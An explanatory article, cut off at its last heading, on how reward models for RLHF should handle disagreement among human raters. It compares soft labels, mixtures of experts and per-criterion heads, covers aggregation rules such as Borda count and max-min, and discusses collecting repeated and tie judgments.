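# One Reward Model or Several? Soft Labels, Mixtures of Experts and Per-Criterion Heads When Human Raters Disagree

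## Why raters disagree, and the designs that respond to it

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs to predict how well people would like them. Developers build one when no formula measures quality, as with the tone of a chatbot's answer or the look of a poster. They train it on the choices of raters, people who compare or score AI outputs. For each comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters often disagree. Developers can train one model on the share of raters who chose each output, or train several scoring functions if they believe the disagreement has a structure worth keeping. The better choice depends largely on why the raters disagree.

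### From comparisons to a policy

The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well. RLHF is now one stage among several, since developers also train language models on example answers and on problems, such as mathematics, where software can check the result. In Lambert's account, human preference is left to shape mostly style and other subtle qualities, about which people can reasonably differ.

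A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer on top, a head, whose output is a single number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores produce votes. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

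Equal scores predict an even vote, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the prediction. By the same formula, the score difference that matches a given vote is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the difference is ln 2.33 = 0.85. A 90:10 vote gives a difference of 2.20, and no finite difference matches a unanimous vote.

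Training adjusts the scores to minimize −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. If the data contain every vote on a 70:30 pair, the loss for that pair is lowest at a score difference of 0.85. If the developers keep only the majority's choice, the loss continues to fall as the difference grows, so the pair affects training exactly as a 100:0 pair would. Many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to reward models. Standard practice, they write, is to treat raters as interchangeable and conflicting votes as noisy readings of one common truth.

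Policy training can magnify the score difference that a reward model learns from a split vote. The standard objective that Halpern and colleagues describe is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(βs), where s is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. With β = 1, a score difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.33. With β = 5, it multiplies them by about 69. If the odds were even before training, the policy would then almost always produce A rather than B, although three in ten raters preferred B.

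### The designs

When five raters compare a long and a short answer to the same question, three might prefer the long one and two the short one.

An aggregate reward model is a single scoring function trained on all raters' pooled labels. Instead of the majority's choice, its training target can be a soft label, the fraction of raters who preferred the long answer. Here the soft label is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Developers can add agreement weighting, which gives more influence to comparisons with more agreement, so this 3:2 pair affects the model less than a 5:0 pair would. Every user gets the same policy, which leans mildly toward long answers.

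A mixture of experts contains several scoring functions, the experts, and a gate, which computes a weight for each expert from the prompt, the rater or other context. *MiCRo* (2025), for example, assumes that every label comes from one of K hidden subpopulations of raters, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and that the weights depend on the prompt. The predicted vote is the weighted average of the experts' predictions. Suppose one expert gives the long answer a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 15%, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture predicts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, the same as the aggregate model. But the mixture also keeps the two strong, opposite predictions separate. A developer could use them to give long answers to some users and short answers to others, if the gate has information that distinguishes those users.

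Per-criterion heads split the score by quality instead of by group. Each head scores one named quality, and raters normally have to label each quality separately. Suppose the long answer leads by 1.5 on completeness and trails by 1.0 on concision. A rater who puts 70% of the weight on completeness and 30% on concision prefers the long answer by 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.75. A rater with the opposite weights prefers the short answer by 0.25. The two raters agree on how the answers compare on each quality but weight the qualities differently. Someone still has to choose the weights before the heads' scores can be used to train a policy.

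### Where a split vote comes from

The same 3:2 vote can arise in at least six ways. The last column below gives the response that best suits each one based on the designs' assumptions, though experiments could show that another works better.

| Source | What happened among the five raters | Response it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some misread an answer, clicked carelessly, or had no preference and had to choose | Aggregate model, with agreement weighting to dampen noisy pairs |
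| Shared order with noise | All five rank the long answer slightly higher, and two departed from that ranking by chance | Aggregate model with soft labels, since the vote share shows how close the answers are |
| Stable personal taste | Each has a lasting preference about length, but no group of raters shares a wider pattern | Aggregate model for one policy; scores fitted to each rater for personal ones |
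| Factions | Two belong to a group that consistently prefers short, plain answers | Mixture of experts |
| Different weights on the same criteria | All find the long answer more complete and the short one quicker to read | Per-criterion heads |
| Ambiguous prompt | The question has two readings, and each answer fits one | A clearer prompt, or a policy that asks what the user meant; failing that, a soft label |

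Random error shows up when raters judge the same answers twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59%, not far from a coin toss, where they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, raters who had a usual choice for each pair and made it 80% of the time would match their earlier choices 68% of the time. Ten people is a small sample, but errors at around this rate would split many panels of five even if all five raters had the same tastes.

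*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty raters picked the better of two AI responses and then had to justify the choice. On four trials each, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Raters failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials. This suggests that many labels record a weak preference that could reverse on another day or with another layout. The original choices need not have been random, though, and some justifications still fitted the response the rater had actually picked.

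Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also describe disagreement that looks like a difference in taste but comes from the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Such raters can give exactly the same answers when asked again, and the remedy is a clearer instruction rather than an extra expert.

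Ambiguity in the prompt is harder to measure. For example, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if "Malaysia" means the Federation of Malaya, and from 1963 if it includes Sabah and Sarawak. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian raters to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt, rather than pick one winner as usual. Three raters judged each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. But raters accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The result is good evidence that picking a single winner hides other acceptable answers, but weak evidence that raters read the prompts differently. The raters' written justifications are more useful for showing such differences.

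Nobody can tell from a split vote alone why raters disagreed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous labels, which do not record which rater gave them. A 50:50 vote could come from a population in which everyone chooses at random, from two halves with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must choose. The paper measures persistent disagreement, the part that remains when the same raters judge the same comparison again, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a population that votes 60:40, as in the running example, every value from 0 to 0.96 fits the data. Collecting more anonymous votes does not narrow this range, because it only makes the estimate of the 60:40 split more precise. Developers need a different kind of label, such as repeat judgments by the same rater. Even then, a high value would not show whether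 the disagreement came from personal taste, factions or different weights, because all of these persist.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets of chatbot comparisons that had previously been released only with merged votes. In MultiPref, four raters chose a winner or a tie for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treat a gap of one point between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as significant.

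A pair counts as diverging if its raters disagreed on which answer was better, unless every rater gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

A single dissenter can make a pair diverge, so the larger figures could include a lot of noise. Four raters who have the same preferences but each choose the wrong response one time in ten would split on 34% of pairs. This comparison is rough because it ignores ties and the filter for slight preferences. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the 11% and 15% of pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

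Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause of disagreement into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
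| Complexity, or how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so the running example, with its long and short answers, is typical. Underspecified tasks, meaning ambiguous prompts, account for about a fifth of disagreements. The row for errors covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or mind less than others do. The causes also vary with the material. Disputes over safety refusals make up a good part of the MultiPref sample but do not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample. A design that works well for one dataset may therefore work poorly for another.

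Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt play a part in over 75% of them. They also found that ordinary reward models score pairs that divide raters about as decisively as pairs with high agreement. Their method doesn't fully support the conclusion about preferences. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and they agreed only moderately with one another when sorting the disagreements (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nobody asked the raters to judge the same pair twice, so a disagreement about length could reflect a passing mood. Even a lasting disagreement could come from personal taste, from a group that likes short answers, or from different weights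 on completeness and concision, and these call for different designs.

### The case for a single model

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two panels of five, rank images from four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and color harmony. They considered whether the rankings were random, followed a weak shared order with noise, or reflected groups of designers with incompatible tastes. From statistical tests, chiefly one that counts circular majorities, they concluded that the designers had a weak shared order and no factions. They argue that an aggregate model with agreement-weighted soft labels should therefore work better than a mixture of experts, because the mixture has "no factional structure to recover".

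This is a prediction, because Zhu and colleagues did not train a mixture to compare with an aggregate model. The model they trained has a separate head for each criterion. The prediction holds only if their tests could have detected factions in a panel of five and a mixture gains nothing from other kinds of persistent disagreement.

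## Decide whether one policy or several will be trained

Even when raters form factions, a mixture of experts may bring no benefit if one policy will serve everyone. Policy training needs a single number for each output, so developers must combine the experts' scores. The mixture is then worth using only if the combined score is better than an aggregate model's.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of rater, who compare summaries of different lengths. The table shows how much each type values each summary. These values, called rewards, are on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a summary with a reward higher by 1 wins 73% of votes.

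| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The average reward is the mean over the types, weighted by how many people belong to each. A single policy can reach 4/3 at most, by writing short summaries, long ones or some of each. Three policies that each gave one type its favorite would reach (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. Even a policy that always wrote medium summaries would reach 1, so in this example a better way of combining scores gains at most 1/3, while moving from one policy to three gains at least 5/3. But the gain from three policies depends on knowing which type each user belongs to.

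Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to train a single policy anyway. The system may be unable to tell users apart, or a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

### The case for average reward

Training one policy requires deciding how to combine the types' rewards. Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that votes cannot fully determine a type's rewards, however many are collected. For example, adding 10 to all three of type C's rewards would not change its votes. A sensible rule for combining rewards should therefore rank the outputs in the same order whether the developers use the original or the shifted rewards.

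Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) passes this test. The ranking must stay the same when a constant is added to any type's rewards, so the difference between two outputs' combined scores can depend only on the differences in each type's rewards. Linear functions are the only well-behaved ones with that property. Giving every person equal weight yields the average reward. Adding 10 to type C's rewards raises all three averages by 10/3 and doesn't change their order.

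Judging a policy by its worst-off type fails the test. A policy that always writes medium summaries gives every type a reward of 1. A policy that picks short or long by coin toss gives types A and B 2 each and type C 0. The medium policy wins because its worst-off type gets more. Adding 10 to all of type C's rewards doesn't change anyone's votes, but the coin toss then wins, because its worst-off types get 2 and the medium policy's get 1.

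### What a pooled model learns instead

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an aggregate model ranks outputs by their Borda count rather than their average reward. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model at its lowest loss ranks outputs by Borda count, which is their win rate against random alternatives. At that point, the model's predicted win rate for each output equals the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the output's score, so outputs that win more often score higher. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a model that can score each output independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for every output and follow the Borda count only approximately. Halpern and colleagues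 also describe a theorem showing that a linear model can give the lower score to an output that every rater prefers.

In the summary example, types A and C each prefer medium to short with probability 73%, and type B does so with probability 5%. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of votes against short and, by symmetry, 50.3% against long. It has the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward. Type B loses three points when medium replaces short, while A and C gain only one each. However, the logistic curve flattens as differences grow, so B's large loss changes the vote share little more than a moderate loss would.

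The harm in this case is small. A 50.3% vote corresponds to a score lead of 0.013. Even with β = 5 in the policy formula, training would multiply the odds of medium over short by only 1.07, so the policy would treat the three lengths almost equally. Training on the average reward would instead multiply the odds of short over medium by 5.3.

In a more worrying example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, giving it a reward of 1 and the alternative 0.5. The other 10% find that response offensive and give it −10 and the alternative 0.5. The offensive response wins 56% of votes, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5. Keeping only each panel's majority choice makes the problem worse, because random panels of five would choose the offensive response 61% of the time, and very large panels would almost always choose it.

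Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

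If hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each output's reward, the Borda count and the average reward usually put outputs in the same order. This closely matches what Zhu and colleagues report about their designers, who share an order with some noise. If they are right, an aggregate model would rank the images correctly, and a single policy would gain nothing from a mixture of experts.

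Unlike the average reward, the Borda count depends on which alternatives the developers show raters. Shirali and colleagues measured this with 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's reward for each answer option from how often the group chose it, and calculated the Borda counts. They then varied how often each option appeared as an alternative. This could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

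For most of the questions, though, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the political groups often answered alike. The survey is also an imperfect substitute for ratings of AI outputs, because someone who says they are unlikely to buy an electric car is describing their own plans rather than judging which answer a chatbot should give everyone.

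### What separate scores can add to a single policy

Separate scores could correct the pooled ranking, but not if the labels are anonymous. The same 56% vote in the example of the offensive response could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers that response, by 0.24 in reward. The average reward would then favor that response, whereas in the original example it favors the alternative. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from such data. Developers need some information about the raters, such as which labels came from the same person.

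*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a method can lose without this information. It scores each user's benefit from an output from 0 to 1 and assumes the same level of vote noise for every user. If users choose the best possible output over the worst 73% of the time, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee more than about 92% of the highest achievable average benefit. At 99%, that limit falls to about 43%. More reliable votes make the problem harder because they show which output a user prefers but little about how much. Ordinary reward models have even weaker guarantees. Nash learning, which trains a policy whose outputs no rival policy can beat in head-to-head votes, reaches the limit without a mixture of experts. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

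When developers know the raters' types, they can fit a reward function for each type, average the results and train one policy on the average. This is the clearest use for experts when training only one policy. Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical than training the policy directly on votes, because of an odd property of unanimous panels.

Suppose that every panel contains one rater of each type. In the summary example, all three raters prefer medium to short in 2.5% of panels, and all three prefer short to medium in 6.9%. Short therefore wins by 2.7 to 1 among unanimous panels, which matches the ranking by average reward, even though medium wins most individual votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of this ratio always equals the number of types times the difference in average reward. A developer could get the right ranking by training on the unanimous panels alone,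 but would have to discard the nine panels in ten that are split. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every split panel.

This does not justify agreement weighting in general. When raters join panels at random, unanimous panels favor whichever output wins the pooled vote, so training on them reproduces the pooled ranking.

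Shirali and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They replaced the human labels with votes from three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one mid-length. A reward model trained on pooled labels, each from a randomly chosen type, ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. A reward model trained on pairs where all three types agreed reached 93.9% and did better in all five runs. For policies trained directly on the votes, the same change raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%.

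A real project would probably gain less. The simulated types differed only in their preference for length, and the researchers drew new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so they lost no pairs to disagreement. The pooled model was also right about nine times in ten, even in a population designed to disagree about length.

With separate scores, a developer can also combine them cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their models output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons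 fell from 68% to 66%. With the same model's average scores, the rate was 32%, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. Their model has no experts, but a developer could apply a similar rule to a mixture by penalizing outputs that any expert scores very low.

A mixture can also predict votes better without improving the policy. Suppose three equal factions rank three responses X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two thirds of raters then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same vote shares to show that no single set of scores can fit such a cycle. Each response would have to score 0.69 higher than the next, so X would have to score 2.08 higher than itself. The best single model gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 50:50 votes. A mixture with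 one expert per faction can predict the two-thirds votes, but if the factions' preferences are equally strong, averaging the experts' scores also gives all three responses the same score. A policy trained on that average would be no different from one trained on the single model. Better vote prediction is therefore not enough to justify a mixture when only one policy will be trained.

### Are strengths of preference comparable?

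The case for average reward depends on a point of reward meaning the same for everyone. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether strengths of preference can be compared between people, and votes make the problem worse because they measure the strength of a preference only relative to the noise in the rater's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who picks the long answer nine times in ten has a reward difference of 2.20 between the two answers, and one who picks the short answer six times in ten has a difference of 0.41 in the other direction. The first rater may care more than five times as much about length or just read more carefully.

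Gölz and colleagues avoid the question by assuming the same scale and the same noise for every user. In practice, a group of hurried raters would lose influence over the average, and a rater whose choices never varied would have an infinite reward difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

This gives the Borda count a better defense than the summary example suggests. It counts votes without comparing strengths of preference. Halpern and colleagues note that it favors outputs that most people find acceptable over polarizing ones, though critics object that this rewards blandness. Developers who don't trust comparisons of strength have a principled reason to keep an aggregate model with soft labels. They should then choose carefully which alternatives raters see, because the ranking depends on them. The Borda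 count is not neutral either, since raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

Shirali and colleagues concede that choosing a combining rule is a social and policy question, and that in some cases people may have no reward function to average. In those cases, the aim would have to be defined by the votes themselves, as in Nash learning.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, reject the average for a different reason: it can serve a minority badly. They note that learning a reward function for each group does not settle how to train one policy. They use max-min aggregation, which aims to maximize the lowest group reward. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy toward its preferences. This requires a separate score for each group, because a pooled score cannot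 show which group is worst off.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. On the same pair of groups, a policy trained on a single reward model beat the starting policy 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy's win rates were 57.5% and 60%.

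Much of that advantage may come from the data, because the max-min policy's reward models learned from equal numbers of raters from each group. A single reward model trained on an equal split led to 56% and 52%, which narrows the minority's gain from 15 points to 8. Each test used only 50 prompts, so an 8-point gap could be chance. The experiment more clearly supports checking the balance of the rater pool before building anything more complex.

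Max-min has the problem with arbitrary constants described above. Developers can reduce it by measuring each group's win rate against the starting policy, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in their evaluation, since win rates don't depend on the constants. But the result still depends on how they divide people into groups. If they split one group in two, or mistake a cluster of careless raters for a faction, the new group could control the policy whenever it has the lowest score.

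Nash welfare, the product of people's rewards, is a less extreme rule. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average reward, and the first has higher Nash welfare. But Nash welfare also depends on the arbitrary constants.

### Serving each user, or a range of views

The argument for separate scores is much stronger if the aim is to give different users different answers. One model can act as several policies by taking information about the user as an input. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that adapts to the groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and the method needs only one comparison per person.

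The test used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Each group's score was the benefit from its best fixed choice divided by the benefit from the learned policy, so lower is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with the adaptive policy and 1.28 with a single policy from Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the benefit of its best fixed choice, instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text, but the result shows that group membership can be useful even with very little data per person.

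The system needs each user's group membership during deployment as well as training. This information could come from account settings, custom instructions or remembered conversations. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it is unrelated to preferences, no adaptive policy can offer a better worst-case guarantee than a single policy. Small groups also increase the total amount of data needed, because accuracy for a group depends on how many of its raters take part. A mixture whose gate works only for known raters is of little use for new users unless the developers can place them in a group.

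Per-criterion heads can make groups unnecessary, because a user could set the weights on completeness and concision directly, or the system could estimate them from a few choices. The system could also show several answers at once. In the summary example, letting users pick from all three lengths yields the full average of 3 without having to infer their types, but it takes more of their time. Halpern and colleagues also describe systems that write a statement most people can accept, or that use a different expert's policy on different occasions. Switching between policies preserves variety but doesn't match answers to users. In the summary example, picking a type's favorite at random would yield an average of 1.22, slightly below the best single policy.

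Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit how far it goes. Within one product, a developer could personalize length and format but train a single policy for factual accuracy and safety refusals. Length and format caused many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied.

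## Collect labels that can reveal structure

Developers can build separate scores only from labels that show how raters differ, whether they plan one policy or several. Most preference data consist of anonymous forced choices, in which raters must pick one of two outputs. Saravanan and colleagues proved that such labels cannot be used to determine why a vote split, and worked out which additions to the task would help. The table shows three populations that would each split 50:50 on a comparison.

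| Population | Forced choices | Same rater asked twice | With a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50:50 | Choices match half the time | 50:50, no ties |
| Two halves with firm, opposite preferences | 50:50 | Choices always match | 50:50, no ties |
| Nobody has a preference | 50:50 | Choices match half the time | All ties |

Developers need both repeated questions and a tie option to distinguish three populations: one split into two halves with firm, opposing preferences, one that chooses at random, and one with no preference. Asking the same raters the same question again identifies the split population, but can't distinguish random choice from the lack of a preference. A tie option identifies the raters with no preference, but gives the same result for the random and split populations.

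### What a repeated judgment measures

Suppose a rater chooses output A with probability p each time. Two separate judgments by that rater differ with probability 2p(1 − p), since the rater can pick A then B, or B then A. The average of this probability over all raters is 2(P − mean of p²), where P is the average of p and therefore A's share of the vote. Two different raters disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), or 2(P − P²). Subtracting the same-rater average from this leaves 2(mean of p² − P²), which is twice the variance of p across raters.

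Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as four times this variance, so that it runs from 0 to 1. This gives a simple identity:

disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with themselves = persistent disagreement / 2

When votes split 70:30 between A and B, two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B, raters never disagree with themselves. The gap between the two disagreement rates is then 0.42 − 0 = 0.42, and persistent disagreement is 0.84, the most that a 70:30 vote allows. If every rater instead chooses A 70% of the time, raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so the gap is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.

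Most real comparisons will fall in between. Suppose every rater has a favorite and chooses it 80% of the time, which would fit the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. They then disagree with themselves 32% of the time. If they vote 70:30 for A, five sixths of them favor A and one sixth favor B. The gap is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10, so persistent disagreement is only 0.20, even though every rater has a lasting preference. A low value shows that most of the disagreement is unstable, but it doesn't rule out factions.

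The data in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't be used to measure the gap, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no second rater saw the same pairs. Measuring it requires data on both kinds of disagreement for the same material.

Developers also have to calculate self-disagreement from pairs of repeated answers. *LLMEval* (2023), a study of ways to evaluate language models, repeated about 2% of its tasks and gave a consistency score of 75% to a rater who answered 1, 1, 1 and 0. Only three of the six possible pairs of those answers match, so the self-disagreement rate to use in the identity is 50%.

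### Why estimates must be pooled

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough to decide what to do about each comparison. Under their rule, a comparison with many ties calls for further questions, one with high persistent disagreement calls for personalization, and any other calls for averaging out the noise. The required number depends on the margin Γ, the smallest distance between any comparison's true value and the threshold for a decision. For Q comparisons and a probability δ of making any mistake, this many pairs of repeated judgments per comparison is enough:

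(32 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

With 100 comparisons, a margin of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, this is 800 × ln 12,000, or about 7,500 repeats per comparison. The guarantee also requires about 30,000 single forced choices and 470 judgments with a tie option. All 100 comparisons together need about 4.6 million judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour for a half-hour task with 15 comparisons, or about 47 cents per comparison. At that price, the labels would cost over $2 million.

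This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer labels would often be enough. In the paper's simulations, 512 forced choices per comparison, with at most 64 repeats and 64 judgments that allowed ties, were sufficient to distinguish three well-separated kinds of comparison. Even that is far more than the three to five raters per comparison in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Developers can solve this in practice by pooling comparisons. The identity also holds for averages, so the mean gap across many comparisons is half the mean persistent disagreement. Suppose developers repeat 1,000 different comparisons once each and find that raters contradict themselves 32% of the time. That figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which adds about 0.06 of uncertainty to the estimate of persistent disagreement. Repeating 2% of the tasks, as in *LLMEval*, would yield 1,000 repeats in a dataset of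 50,000 labels. Developers can also pool within a category, such as pairs that differ mainly in length, but the estimates will be less precise. Pooling cannot show which individual comparisons divide people.

If developers compute disagreement between raters from the observed vote share of each small panel, the pooled estimate will be too low. With five votes on a 70:30 comparison, the estimate of persistent disagreement is too low by 0.84/5 = 0.17 on average, and adding more comparisons doesn't correct this. Developers can remove the bias by instead counting how many of the panel's ten pairs of raters disagree.

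### How repeats can mislead

The identity assumes that raters judge afresh the second time. If they remember their earlier choices, their preferences will seem firmer than they are. In the 70:30 comparison where everyone chooses at random, if raters copy half of their earlier answers from memory, self-disagreement falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and persistent disagreement seems to be 0.42 when it is really 0.

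Developers can reduce this problem by waiting before repeating a pair, hiding earlier choices and swapping the order of the outputs. Swapping also exposes raters who always pick the output on the left and would otherwise look perfectly consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. However, those raters were judging how similar two responses were, and preferences may well be less stable.

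A long delay causes the opposite problem, because tastes can change. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Raters whose tastes have changed look the same as raters who choose carelessly, so the estimate of persistent disagreement will be too low. Developers could repeat some comparisons after a day and others after two weeks. If the match rates are similar, neither memory nor changing tastes is likely to have much effect.

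Even stable disagreement may not come from distinct groups of raters, so developers also need the same raters' choices on other comparisons. If one group prefers short answers, raters who pick the short answer in one comparison will tend to pick short answers in others. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, studied inconsistent choices in general and showed that an analyst can recover the number of distinct preferences behind them by minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices.

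Repeats also don't reveal raters who read the instructions differently from others but consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding them by asking several questions about the same quality and checking whether groups answer those questions differently, or by asking raters how they understood the instruction.

### What a tie option adds

Forcing raters to choose can create an apparent preference that they don't have. The table at the start of this section assumes that raters with no preference choose evenly, but they might favor whichever answer looks more thorough. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference but pick the long answer three times in four when they have to choose, while the 60% who care about length are evenly divided. The long answer then gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of the vote. This is the same 3:2 split as in the running example, and a soft label would turn it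 into a score difference of 0.41.

Many raters use a tie option when they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 usable judgments, or 18%. A tie option leaves fewer votes on which output is better, but it also keeps out preferences that raters would otherwise have had to invent.

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that the rater can't compare them, perhaps because the prompt is ambiguous. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single tie button gives only the total number of ties, while separate buttons for the two reasons show how common each is. The distinction is useful because an ambiguous prompt may need rewriting, while equally good answers need no action.

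Developers can also train on the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. It uses the Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that assigns a probability to ties.

### Why three outputs reveal more than two

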